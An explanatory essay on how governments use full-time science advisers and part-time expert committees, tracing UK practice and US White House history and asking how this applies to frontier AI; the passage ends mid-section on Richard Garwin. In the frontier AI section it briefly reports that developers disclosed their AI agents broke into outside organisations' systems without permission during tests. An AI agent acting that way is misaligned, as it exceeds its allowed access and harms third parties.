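# Full-time science advisers and part-time scientific committees in government, and their use for frontier AI

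## Two ways for a government to employ scientists as advisers

Ministers often have to decide questions that depend on scientific evidence, such as whether a chemical is safe in food or how to respond to an epidemic. A government can employ a full-time science adviser, a scientist who works all or most of the week advising ministers or a head of government. It can also appoint a part-time advisory committee, a standing group of outside experts who advise the government for some days a year and keep their jobs in universities, companies or charities.

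The United Kingdom is a convenient example because it uses both kinds of adviser and has written rules for each. *We’re hiring*, a government recruitment notice last updated in May 2026, describes both kinds of post. A chief scientific adviser works directly for a government department or an arm's-length body (a public agency that operates at some distance from ministers), usually for at least four days a week and for at least three years. Committee members work part-time alongside their existing jobs, and their hours and length of appointment vary between committees. The government advertises committee posts to scientists who would like to influence policy "without moving away from academia". Much of the difference between the two arrangements arises because a chief scientific adviser changes employer and a committee member does not.

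### Chief scientific advisers

The top post is government chief scientific adviser. The adviser gives the prime minister and cabinet independent scientific advice and works to improve the way government uses scientific evidence, according to the notice *Professor Dame Angela McLean takes up role of Government Chief Scientific Adviser*. Prime minister Harold Wilson appointed the first, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966 as part of an effort to modernise the civil service, according to *Government chief scientific adviser*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Dame Angela McLean has held the post since April 2023. Her official biography, *Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, lists her as a professor of mathematical biology at Oxford until that month. She was previously chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence.

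McLean also leads the Government Office for Science, which operates independently but is administratively part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The department took that name in July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the separate science ministry and shared out its functions, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

No statute defines the chief scientific adviser's post, whereas the chief medical officer's has a basis in law. Sources also differ on the reporting line. The Institute for Government says the adviser reports to the cabinet secretary, who is the most senior civil servant, and to the prime minister, but the government's own *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* (2020) names only the cabinet secretary. Without a statutory role, the adviser depends on access and reputation. That access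 can be very close in a crisis. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, Sir David King, then in the post, met the prime minister at least daily for six weeks.

One scientist cannot be an expert in everything a cabinet asks about. The Institute for Government reports that Sir John Beddington, who followed King, described the role as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". A mathematical biologist in the post will spend a good deal of time on other subjects, and she is useful there if she knows whom to ask, can judge the answers and gets them to the right minister in time.

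Most departments also have a chief scientific adviser. Under the *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, this should usually be a distinguished scientist or engineer from outside government, who joins at a senior grade and can expect a seat on the department's executive board. The adviser speaks directly to the secretary of state, checks that the evidence behind policies is sound, and oversees the work of the department's scientific committees. The guidance also makes the adviser a "licensed dissident", someone inside the department whose job includes telling it when it is wrong. The departmental advisers meet every week under the government chief scientific adviser, where they can raise problems that no single department is responsible for.

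Advisers usually work four days a week, but there are exceptions. Professor Ian Young, chief scientific adviser to the Food Standards Agency (Labmate Online, *Professor Ian Young appointed FSA's chief scientific adviser*, 2025), serves part-time and remains a hospital consultant in Belfast and a professor at Queen's University. Professor Sir John Edmunds became chief scientific adviser at the foreign ministry, the FCDO, on secondment from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, where he is a professor. Both men hold a government post while still belonging to an outside institution, so an adviser's title does not show where else his or her loyalties may lie.

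People also move from one role to the other. Professor Sarah Sharples was chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport from July 2021 to October 2025. By April 2026 she was a dean at the University of Manchester and had joined the Council for Science and Technology, a part-time body that advises the prime minister (*Professor Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology*, 2026). She brought four years' experience of how a ministry uses advice, which most outside experts lack.

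A much larger scientific staff works below the chief scientific advisers. The 2020 guidance put the number of scientists and engineers in government at roughly 13,000 to 15,000, counting policy officials with a scientific background. They supply most of a government's in-house expertise, meaning enough scientific knowledge among permanent staff to question outside advice. A department without such people can commission a report from eminent outsiders, but it will struggle to tell a strong report from a weak one. The announcement of a new plan for this workforce, *New strategy sets out future of science and engineering capability across government* (2026), emphasizes how departments develop and keep such staff.

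### Committees and the officials behind them

The Institute for Government counts more than 70 scientific advisory committees and councils across the UK government, on subjects from the misuse of drugs to emergencies. The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), which the government last revised in March 2024, sets out the rules for them. The code uses "council" for a body that covers all of a department's science and "committee" for one with a narrower topic, but both consist of outside experts who serve part-time.

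Every such body has a sponsoring department, the ministry or agency that sets it up, pays for it and receives its advice. The sponsor decides whether members get a fee and is responsible for providing the staff, training and contacts they need. It also gives the committee a customer for its advice. The code places some emphasis on this, because a committee that does not know who wants its advice is unlikely to have any effect.

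The secretariat consists of the officials who prepare the committee's papers, run its meetings and draft its reports. They usually come from the sponsoring department, so they know what the department is working on and can tell colleagues what the committee is thinking. But this also means that the people who draft the committee's advice work for the body that will receive it. The code therefore requires the secretariat to be impartial. It must guard against introducing bias into papers, meetings or reports, and departmental interests must not constrain it.

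The chair of a science advisory council has less contact with ministers than a chief scientific adviser does. At the environment ministry, Defra, the science minister oversees the department's council and meets its chair once or twice a year, according to Defra's *SAC handbook 2021* (2021). King met the prime minister daily during an emergency, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a chief scientific adviser with a seat on the executive board meets the department's leaders routinely, while the chair of a council has to arrange meetings with them.

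The code generally excludes government officials from committee membership because their presence could create a conflict of interest and make the committee look less independent. Officials may attend as observers or to explain a particular item. The Council for Science and Technology is an exception, since the government chief scientific adviser is one of its two chairs and the Government Office for Science provides its secretariat.

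Different rules of conduct also apply to the two groups. The government has a short set of principles for its dealings with independent scientific advisers. Under the *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, these principles protect committee members but do not cover employed advisers, who have their own professional codes. An outside expert who thinks a department has broken the principles complains first to the department's chief scientific adviser and then, if that fails, to the government chief scientific adviser. The full-time adviser is therefore also responsible for protecting the committee within the department.

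### Advice, decisions and interests

Ministers make the decisions, whether their advisers are full-time scientists or part-time committees. A committee can report that a substance causes harm at a given dose, but a minister deciding whether to ban it must also consider cost, law, the alternatives and what voters will accept, and answers to Parliament for those judgements. The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* asks committees to bear in mind that policy depends on factors besides their advice.

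Ministers may reject a committee's advice, but government rules make it harder to do so quietly. Under the *Principles of scientific advice to government*, a minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the chair before making a final decision, particularly where the public interest is large. The 2020 guidance adds that departments should publicly explain their reasons when a decision appears to go against the scientific advice.

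In a letter in the summer of 2026, for example, the Council for Science and Technology advised the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to create a cross-government taskforce on chemicals. It warned that responsibilities for the sector were "fragmented across departmental agendas", as reported in Civil Service World's *Burnham advised to create cross-government chemicals taskforce* (2026). Burnham is free to decide whether to create the taskforce. The letter also shows that the boundary between scientific advice and policy is hard to keep. Its advice is at least as much about how to organise ministries as about chemistry, and it is fair to ask how far a scientist's training bears on that.

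Scientific advice is also distinct from the representation of interests. Trade associations, unions and campaign groups may legitimately tell a government what they want, whereas a scientific committee's job is to tell it what the evidence supports. Under the UK code, committee members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their profession, their employer or an interest group, and have a duty to act in the public interest. A member who passes on an organisation's view must make clear whose view it is. Individual committees include the same rule in their own terms, as in a *Code of practice* for committees that work with the Food Standards Agency and the health department. Some advisory bodies, however, include a representative member, who is appointed to speak for an industry or group and not to give independent judgement.

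Members who follow this rule can still have a conflict of interest, which is a private interest, such as a salary or shares, that could influence a person's official judgement, whether or not it does. For example, a toxicologist employed by a chemical company may sit on a UK committee as a toxicologist and give an honest opinion, but still have a conflict because the company pays their salary. The code acknowledges that suitably qualified people will probably have some connection with the field, and it relies on members to declare their interests and withdraw from discussion where a conflict exists. Full-time government employment removes most of this problem but creates another, because advisers then depend for their jobs on the organisation they are supposed to challenge.

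### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse data and answer questions in many fields. Developers increasingly deploy them as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Only a few companies, called frontier AI developers, build these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and several companies in China.

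Governments want advice on these models because the same abilities that make them useful could also help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. The British government has begun to spend on the problem, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Officials have a difficulty in judging a model's dangers that they do not have with most chemicals or foods, because the developers themselves do most of the testing, on models that outsiders may not have seen. An evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model closely. The danger is not wholly hypothetical, since OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into the real systems of outside organisations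 without permission during tests.

The United Kingdom has placed its main public evaluator, the AI Security Institute, close to the prime minister. In the July 2026 reorganisation, the institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, and the prime minister set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Lord Vallance, McLean's predecessor as government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026).

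A government that needs a toxicologist without ties to a particular manufacturer can look in universities, hospitals and public laboratories. But much of the most detailed knowledge of frontier models is held by people who work for the developers. A government can try to hire these people, who would then stop drawing a salary from the company but might still own its shares and have friends there. It can appoint them to a committee while they keep their jobs, which gives it current knowledge from people whose employer has a stake in their advice. Or it can do without them and accept that its advisers may know less than the companies they are judging. The government therefore has to decide which parts of the work to give to full-time officials and which to outside experts, and whether an adviser may work for the company under assessment.

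## The full-time science adviser

Officials usually draft papers, drop some options and estimate the cost of others before a technical question reaches a president or prime minister, and by then a scientific objection is hard to raise. A full-time science adviser who works in the same building can hear that a decision is coming and read the early drafts, while a committee that meets once a month may learn of the decision only after it is made.

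The history of the White House is a long test of the value of having a full-time science adviser present. It had a part-time committee without a full-time adviser from 1951, added the adviser in 1957 and abolished both in 1973. *Presidential Science Advice* (Simmons, 1975), a memorandum for President Gerald Ford's staff, reports that one insider compared the arrangement to a heart transplant that met a real need but that the patient finally rejected.

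### Access and its price

President Dwight Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser in 1957. He asked his cabinet to give Killian "full access to all plans, programs, and activities" involving science and technology. He also let Killian attend cabinet meetings that touched on science, and meetings of the National Security Council, where the president and his senior colleagues discuss defence and foreign policy.

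Killian described the resulting work in papers he sent to vice president Nelson Rockefeller in March 1975. He and his staff appraised proposals for new weapons, helped the president defend his decisions on them, and helped him judge between rival programmes from the armed services. Killian also briefed the president before press conferences. Most of this work could not wait for a monthly committee meeting.

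An adviser on the president's staff can also discuss, in confidence, options that the president may never adopt. Eugene Skolnikoff, who had worked for the early advisers, and Harvey Brooks, who had sat on the president's committee, explained why confidentiality matters in *Science Advice in the White House?* (1975). If an option becomes public early, lobbies can organise against it. If the president then rejects it, the publicity embarrasses him, and next time he will consult his advisers only after making up his mind. But outsiders can keep secrets too. Killian wrote that the White House had 200 to 300 outside experts on its panels at various times, and that nobody ever traced a leak to them. He was defending his own record, but if he was right, confidentiality is a weaker argument for a full-time post than daily availability.

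Working full time also helps an adviser get advice carried out. In early 1958 a panel of the president's committee recommended turning an existing aeronautics body into a civilian space agency. Killian, Rockefeller and the budget director put the proposal to Eisenhower in a joint memorandum, and he approved it. After Congress created the agency, NASA, Killian chaired the group that divided missions and facilities between it and the Defense Department. A committee of professors could have written the original recommendation, but carrying it out took months of negotiation between departments by someone who spoke for the president.

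This position has several disadvantages. Once advisers leave research, their knowledge becomes outdated, even in their own field. The Science Advisory Committee's *Science and Mobilization*, a public statement of September 1951, recommended that scientists take leave for defence work only for fixed periods, so that they would not spend too long away from their normal activities. Many good scientists will not accept a full-time post.

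The adviser also depends on the person who receives the advice. James Cannon, an aide to President Ford, reviewed the earlier advisers in a draft memorandum of March 1975 and concluded that they had the most trouble when they disagreed with the administration's policy. He thought they had done best when they supplied advice unavailable elsewhere in government. These two findings can conflict, because advice that the rest of government cannot supply will sometimes be advice that the president does not want.

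### William Golden's inquiry

The idea of a presidential science adviser came out of the Korean War, which began in June 1950. Congressional leaders pressed President Harry Truman to revive the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that had organised weapons research in the Second World War. Truman's staff asked William Golden, a Wall Street investor who had spent about three years at the Atomic Energy Commission, to study the question. Golden consulted about 150 people, according to the American Institute of Physics' catalogue entry for the *William T. Golden papers*. He described the inquiry almost forty years later in *Oral History Interview with William T. Golden* (Johnson, 1992).

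In December 1950 Golden advised against reviving the wartime agency. He proposed a single full-time scientist who would report directly to the president and be supported by a committee of scientists. Most of the people he consulted liked the idea. Golden told James Conant, the president of Harvard, that Conant and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer were almost the only ones who did not.

Conant preferred a committee to an individual, and thought that the National Academy of Sciences might recommend names for either. Oppenheimer had "no confidence that any one man" could follow even the main directions of military research. Golden recalled in 1989 that he had replied that it is better to do as well as one can than to have nothing, or an elaborate committee structure. That reply more or less concedes Oppenheimer's point. Golden's plan answered it better by giving the adviser a committee to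 consult. Oppenheimer later accepted the adviser as a kind of minister without portfolio, who would be included in discussions but have no department to run.

People who wanted to protect their own offices opposed the plan and got it changed. The board of the new National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, voted against the proposal in January 1951 because it feared for the foundation's status and funding, but dropped its opposition a month later. General Lucius Clay, a senior figure at the Office of Defense Mobilization, which managed the economic side of the war effort, was harder to persuade. Golden said that Clay did not want a science adviser who reported directly to the president and so competed with him. Truman had already approved Golden's recommendation, but his staff negotiated a compromise in which a committee would sit inside Clay's office and its chairman would have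 the right to go to the president.

In an April 1951 letter to the new chairman, Oliver Buckley, Truman made the committee available to both the director of mobilization and the president, and said he would call upon it for advice "from time to time" (Harry S. Truman Library, 1951). Its eleven members included Conant, Oppenheimer and Killian, but also the director of the National Science Foundation and the chairman of the Pentagon's Research and Development Board. The committee's first task was to advise on the aims of the federal research agencies and the relations between them, so some of its members were reviewing bodies they ran.

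Buckley had led Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. Golden had first wanted Buckley's colleague Mervin Kelly, who knew military research well, but Kelly would not take a full-time job and Bell Laboratories did not want to lose him. The company instead offered Buckley, who was close to retirement. He also had Parkinson's disease, which few people knew. Golden called Kelly courageous and Buckley "timorous", and thought that, as a result, the committee achieved much less than it should have.

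In September 1951, Buckley held the advisory post while still chairman of the board of Bell Laboratories. This may be why sources disagree about who was the first science adviser. Physics Today's *A new member of the science adviser fraternity* counts Buckley as the first official science adviser, whereas PBS (2008) dates the official post to Killian's appointment in 1957. Under the definition used here, Killian was the first full-time science adviser at the White House, and Buckley chaired a part-time advisory committee.

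### Before and after Sputnik

Truman never asked the committee for advice, and its members nearly resigned together, according to Rigden (2007) in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*. They decided to wait and see whether Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, would use them better.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eleven days later Eisenhower met the committee, then chaired by the physicist I. I. Rabi, an old friend of his from Columbia University. Rabi said that many of the policy questions that reached the president had a large scientific component, and he urged Eisenhower to appoint an adviser. Killian added that the adviser would need a committee to support him. Eisenhower agreed to both, and within weeks he appointed Killian, moved the committee into the White House and enlarged it as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

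This was close to the plan that Golden had drawn up in 1950. The committee had eighteen members and met every month except August, according to the Dwight D. Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975). It set up small panels to study particular subjects, and about half of their studies concerned national security. The members chose Killian as their chairman. His small professional staff also worked for the committee, according to the Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977). They helped the panels with technical work, and an executive officer, David Beckler, ran the office day to day. Killian therefore knew what the committee was finding, and its staff knew which decisions the White House was about to make.

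The effect is easiest to see in the debate over a ban on nuclear tests. In June 1955 Eisenhower raised the idea with Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who all opposed it. In early 1958 Killian set up a panel under another physicist, Hans Bethe, to examine whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two arsenals compared, and what a ban would do to the American weapons laboratories. The full committee considered the panel's report and, with one dissenting vote, recommended an end to testing in principle. Eisenhower had wanted a ban before he heard from Killian, so the advice may have strengthened his position more than it changed his mind, but it gave him a scientific case to set against Teller's. He left office without a treaty, and the Kennedy administration agreed to one in 1963.

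Several changes besides the new post could explain why the committee was idle in 1951 but influential in 1958. Eisenhower had replaced Truman, Rabi and Killian had replaced Buckley, and Sputnik had frightened the public. Simmons pointed out that Eisenhower wanted to use his scientists visibly, to reassure people that the missile and space programmes were in good hands. A president with that motive would probably have listened to scientists under almost any arrangement.

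The committee also had a success before Sputnik. In 1954, when it was still in the Office of Defense Mobilization, Eisenhower asked it how to protect the country from surprise attack. It set up a task force, the Technological Capabilities Panel, led by Killian, who was still president of MIT. After the panel's report, the National Security Council gave the missile programme top national priority. The panel's work also led to the Polaris submarine missile and the U-2 spy plane. Killian was describing his own work, but he cited Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's former national security aide, who called the report the high point of the council's record under Eisenhower. These part-time scientists could change defence policy without an adviser in the White House because the president had asked them a clear question and had a council ready to act on the answer.

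The committee did worse when it raised a question that nobody had asked. Early in 1957 the defence secretary cut support for basic research by 10 per cent. Rabi raised the cut with Eisenhower, who was sympathetic but did not act. This suggests that a part-time committee could do excellent work on a problem the president had already recognised, but that a full-time adviser was more useful for noticing that a problem had a scientific side and getting it onto the agenda. Events from 1957 to 1961 are consistent with this, but cannot prove it because of Sputnik.

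### An executive as science adviser

Golden had been willing to take the president's science adviser from industry. In 1989, Johnson asked him whether choosing an executive of a company such as Standard Oil, DuPont or Monsanto would have raised questions. Golden did not think so. He said that the climate in those days was different from that of 1989, and that in his opinion there was no reason for concern "if you are dealing with honorable people".

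The Monsanto example was close to the facts, since the committee of 1951 included Charles Thomas, the president of the Monsanto Chemical Company. It advised on defence research while industry and government laboratories were doing most of the expanded work. The university presidents on the committee had interests too. *Science and Mobilization* encouraged universities to welcome joint defence projects, and the heads of Harvard, MIT and the California Institute of Technology were among the members who issued it. None of this shows that anyone gave slanted advice. The statement also argued that most academic research should remain fundamental, which was not an argument for more military contracts.

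Golden's answer relied on the adviser's character, but even an honourable executive can have a conflict of interest. Golden was probably also thinking of the war. Many of the people he consulted had come from companies and universities to work on radar or the atomic bomb, and few people who knew military research well had no ties to either kind of institution.

The White House soon became concerned about conflicts of interest. The Eisenhower Library's guides list a file on the subject from August 1959, as well as letters about it to or from Killian and his successor, George Kistiakowsky.

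### Decline and abolition

President John F. Kennedy's adviser was Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT and a friend of the president. Congress wanted a science official who could testify before its committees, because a personal assistant to the president could refuse on the ground that his advice was confidential. In 1962 Kennedy created the Office of Science and Technology through a reorganisation plan submitted to Congress. The Senate confirmed the office's director, and congressional committees could question him. Wiesner became director while remaining Kennedy's adviser, so he had to advise the president in private and answer to Congress in public.

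A science adviser could lose influence even if he was the president's friend, as Wiesner was. Kennedy had appointed McGeorge Bundy to handle national security, and Bundy's staff grew quickly. Wiesner continued to attend the National Security Council, but Simmons reported that he had less direct access to Kennedy on defence. He also seems to have played little part in the decision to send astronauts to the Moon, the largest technical commitment of the presidency. In *Scientific Advice And Presidential Choice*, an essay on Golden's record of his inquiry, Bundy later wrote with regret that scientific advice to the White House seemed to have declined in breadth and strength since the war, though the opening paragraphs don't mention that his own office had been one of the science adviser's competitors.

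Lyndon Johnson's presidency tests the post better than Sputnik does, because the office and the committee continued while the adviser's relationship with the president changed. Johnson inherited Donald Hornig, a Princeton chemist whom Kennedy had chosen. Simmons wrote that the two men were "simply not on the same wavelength". Hornig's memoranda were so long and complicated that Johnson's staff attached short notes to explain them. When Hornig tried to protect basic research from wartime cuts, his colleagues came to regard him as a lobbyist for scientists. Although he had a full-time White House post with an office and a staff, he did not have Johnson's attention, and he had little influence on policy in his five years there.

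The committee produced some of its best long-range studies in this period, on pollution, the oceans and the world food supply. Hornig's office also published a broad study of American energy in 1965. Several of these reports identified problems that became crises in the 1970s, but hardly any changed policy. Skolnikoff and Brooks blamed the analysis as much as the politicians. The energy report, for instance, did not explain what a shortage might do to the American economy or to foreign policy. Killian thought the White House had lacked a domestic policy staff to receive such reports and act on them, as the National Security Council had done for defence. Both explanations are plausible, and both mean that a full-time adviser does not guarantee that the government will act on such reports.

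Killian's committee members were mostly physical scientists who had known one another since the war. As the committee's subjects widened to include food, pesticides and pollution, the White House recruited members from the social and biomedical sciences and from industry. Beckler, the executive officer, thought that the committee stopped working as a team and became a set of individual specialists. The adviser needed the committee because one person could not know enough, but broadening it to cover every subject made it harder to use.

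Relations between the president and his science advisers broke down under Richard Nixon. Nixon supported an American supersonic airliner, but a panel of the science committee rejected the project on environmental and economic grounds. He also wanted a missile defence system, and two former science advisers testified against it before Congress in 1969. Nixon got his missile defence but lost a close Senate vote on the airliner in 1971. His second adviser, Edward David of Bell Laboratories, loyally supported the airliner, but in early 1973 Nixon still abolished the adviser's post, the committee and the Office of Science and Technology. He closed the full-time office even though much of the offence had come from people who were not on his staff and were free to disagree in public.

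### The statute of 1976 and the later council

For the next three years the director of the National Science Foundation doubled as science adviser. A similar idea had failed before. In 1954 Eisenhower ordered the foundation to carry out advisory duties, but its director largely ignored the order, as Blanpied (1998) noted in *Inventing US Science Policy*. Skolnikoff and Brooks thought the foundation was badly placed for the work because it could not expect the Defense Department and other large rivals to give it accurate information about their programmes, which even the White House found hard to get.

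They proposed dividing the adviser's work into private counsel to the president and science policy for the whole executive branch, such as reviewing research budgets and programmes that crossed departmental lines. They argued that a law could create a permanent office for the policy work, which could operate fairly openly, but could not make a president confide in anyone. Each new president would have to decide whether to use the head of the office as a personal adviser.

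Congress followed much of this reasoning in 1976, when it established the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The act put into law a function that had previously existed at each president's discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017). The act also provided for an outside committee, which President Jimmy Carter soon disbanded. The office survived, with a small staff and less influence than its supporters had hoped.

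George H. W. Bush restored the pairing of a full-time adviser with a part-time committee in 1990, when he created the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Later presidents have re-established the council in their own form. Evans and Matthews, two science policy scholars at Rice University, describe it as 30 scientists, engineers and industry leaders appointed by the president. The Congressional Research Service put the Energy Department's support for the council at $812,000 in the 2020 financial year, when the science office had a budget of about $5.5 million.

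The statute has kept the office in existence for half a century, but its influence has varied with the president. Rigden judged in 2007 that the advisers since 1976 had been largely isolated. In Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* (2016), former advisers stress that they had to win the president's trust and accept that he would not always follow their advice. Joe Biden gave the post cabinet rank in 2021. In 2025 Donald Trump gave it to Michael Kratsios, who had no scientific training and had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Although Congress had secured an office and an official who could testify, it had not settled what the official should know or whom he should previously have worked for.

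### One adviser for the European Commission

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law, tried having a single science adviser. Its president, José Manuel Barroso, appointed Anne Glover, a molecular biologist who had been chief scientific adviser to the Scottish government. She served from January 2012 until his commission left office in autumn 2014. Glover had a small staff and worked alongside much larger sources of advice, including the commission's own research centre and the European Food Safety Authority.

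In July 2014 Greenpeace, Corporate Europe Observatory and several other campaign groups asked Barroso's successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, to scrap the post. They argued that it gave one person too much influence and undermined the more thorough assessments that the commission's departments obtained. They objected that Glover's advice to Barroso was not public. They also criticized her support for genetically modified crops and accused her of presenting a disputed question as settled.

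Scientific societies and many individual scientists wrote to Juncker in reply. They said that the campaigners were attacking the post because they disliked what Glover had said about the crops, and that removing a scientist from the president's office would weaken the use of evidence in European policy. This fairly answers the complaint about crops, since one adviser's opinion is a poor reason to abolish a post, but it does less to answer the complaint about secrecy. An adviser can speak to a president in private and still publish the evidence behind the advice, much as Skolnikoff and Brooks had suggested for the White House.

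Juncker let the post lapse. The campaigners' letter may have influenced him, but he was also reorganising the president's staff, and the timing alone does not show why. In 2015 the commission created the Scientific Advice Mechanism, with a group of seven part-time advisers from different fields. Commission officials serve as the group's secretariat, Europe's academies review evidence for it, and it publishes its opinions.

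The seven advisers cover more subjects than Glover could, and outsiders can check their reasoning. But they usually work on questions the commission has agreed to put to them. An opinion can take many months to prepare, which is too slow for a decision the president has to make within a week.

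## The part-time committee of outside experts

Members of a part-time advisory committee keep their outside jobs, so their knowledge stays current. A scientist who runs a laboratory for most of the year knows which recent results other researchers trust and which have failed to hold up. The government gets this knowledge cheaply because someone else pays for the research that keeps members up to date.

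A committee also brings together experts from several disciplines. During the Covid pandemic, the government chief scientific adviser drew on public health, virology, epidemiological modelling, paediatrics and behavioural science, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026), a case study of advisory groups. If a modeller assumes that people will obey a rule for three months, a behavioural scientist on the committee can object before the estimate reaches a minister.

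Outside members do not depend on the minister for their income. A minister who dislikes their advice can end the appointment but cannot take away a professorship. Their independence has limits, though, because universities want public money. *Government and academia* (McAlary, Grama and Sigdel, 2026), the main report that the case study accompanies, notes that "engagement and impact" will count for a quarter of the next national assessment of university research, in 2029, and that higher ratings bring more funding. Universities therefore have a financial reason to want their staff on good terms with ministries. This pressure is weaker than a salary, and it probably does more to get academics onto committees than to keep them quiet once there.

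### Four kinds of committee

A standing committee advises on one subject for as long as the government wants it, and its members serve fixed terms. Under the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils*, a strategic council advises on the overall direction of a department's science and on which narrower committees the department needs. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs is a standing committee, despite its name. Parliament created it in 1971, and the home secretary must consult it before changing the legal controls on a drug.

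An emergency group meets for a particular crisis. COBR, the British government's crisis committee, convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose membership changes with the emergency. In the pandemic, SAGE relied on existing groups for influenza modelling and dangerous pathogens, and on a new one for behaviour. It could start work quickly partly because departments had kept those existing groups going in quieter years.

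The newest arrangement is a pool of experts whom officials can call on individually or in small groups. British departments call it a college of experts, and five had one by mid-2026. The culture ministry's college had 58 members by 2025, mostly from 33 universities, and has replaced the ministry's science advisory council. The Institute for Government reports that the college has strong support inside the ministry and has helped with the evidence behind legislation.

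A pool is more flexible than a committee, but members who answer separately do not hear one another's objections and may never reach a common view that a minister would have to accept or reject. Officials also choose whom to ask, so an official who wanted a convenient answer could find one more easily among 58 individuals than in a committee that had to agree on a report. The culture ministry's college reduces this risk a little by holding workshops on particular themes.

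### Sixty days a year

The Institute for Government found that departments ask their college members for very different amounts of time. The science, culture and business ministries, as they were before the July 2026 reorganisation, ran unpaid colleges whose members typically gave up to five days a year. The transport and housing ministries gave members contracts for projects of up to 30 days, or longer on request. Transport offered academics £300 a day, or £9,000 for the full 30 days.

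If a committee has twelve members who each work five days a year, the government gets 60 person-days. A chief scientific adviser who works four days a week, the usual minimum in *We're hiring*, works about 208 days a year before leave, so the committee's total is about 29 per cent of one adviser's time. It is about 27 per cent for an official who works five days a week, or about 220 days a year after leave and public holidays.

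If all twelve members attend four one-day meetings a year, the meetings take up 48 of the 60 days. That leaves each member one day a year to read the papers, comment on drafts and answer letters.

Busy standing committees get more time than this from their members. According to the ACMD's *Annual Report* (2010), the drugs council's full membership met five times in the year to March 2010, and its technical committee met four times. With around 30 members, the full meetings alone could have taken 150 person-days. President Eisenhower's science committee had eighteen members and met eleven times a year, so it would have used nearly 200 person-days even if each meeting lasted only a day. That is close to one official's working year, but it is a lot to ask of people with other jobs.

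Sixty days is enough time to review work that someone else has done. Members can find mistakes in a draft, judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, or point out missing studies. The Evaluation and Trial Advice Panel, a group of unpaid specialists who help officials test whether policies work, has advised on more than 230 projects since 2015. It can advise on so many because the project teams bring their own plans and do the work themselves, so the specialists only need to find the weak points.

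The same 60 days are too few for members to run a programme of experiments, check a company's raw data or follow a fast-changing field week by week. They are also too few for members to see a recommendation through several departments, as James Killian did with the creation of NASA. Members work largely from papers that others have prepared, often the committee's own secretariat. They may notice that something is missing from these papers, but they seldom have time to find it.

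Short deadlines are also a problem for part-time committees. The Home Office's *Working protocol between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council*, agreed in November 2011, ordinarily gives the drugs council at most 20 working days to advise on a temporary ban on a new drug. The council meets five times a year, so it cannot wait for its next meeting. If the threat is urgent, the home secretary may consult only the chair or one delegated member. This is faster, but the minister loses the mix of disciplines that justified having a council.

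Counting the days members work understates what they contribute. A pharmacologist who has studied a drug for twenty years may answer in ten minutes a question that would take an official a month. Members' shortage of time therefore matters most for tasks that need long hours of work, such as testing or monitoring, and much less for judging existing evidence.

### Unused or abolished

Officials may not consult a committee that has no regular place in a department's business, as happened with President Truman's science committee. Such a committee is also easy to close. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation began in 2018 with hopes of a statutory basis. It became a unit of the science ministry in 2024, and in 2025 the government absorbed it into the ministry and its digital service. The UK AI Council, formed in 2019, stopped meeting in 2023. A council on regional inequality, set up in 2022,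 ended under the Labour government.

The Campaign for Science and Engineering told a parliamentary inquiry about a similar clear-out in 2010, in which the government was abolishing or reshaping several scientific committees, including its expert groups on AIDS and vaccination (CaSE, 2010). However, a witness at a parliamentary hearing on a 2013 review of the science advisory councils said that they were "easier to start than to stop" (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence*).

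Both descriptions can be true of different bodies. Some closures are sensible, since a committee can outlast the issue it was set up to advise on, and McAlary and colleagues accept that advisory bodies should change as policy does. But frequent reorganisation makes it harder to recruit members and to get officials into the habit of consulting them. A statute gives some protection, because a minister has to ask Parliament to change the law to abolish the body, though the minister may still be able to replace its members. Parliament replaced a temporary commission on trade and agriculture with a statutory one in 2021 and created a statutory committee on animal sentience in 2022.

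### Richard Garwin and the supersonic airliner

People often say that outside experts can speak more freely than officials because they have less to lose. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM and a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, severely tested this claim. In 1969 he chaired the panel of outside experts that rejected the supersonic airliner Boeing was designing with government money. President Nixon went ahead with the aircraft that September and kept the panel's report secret.

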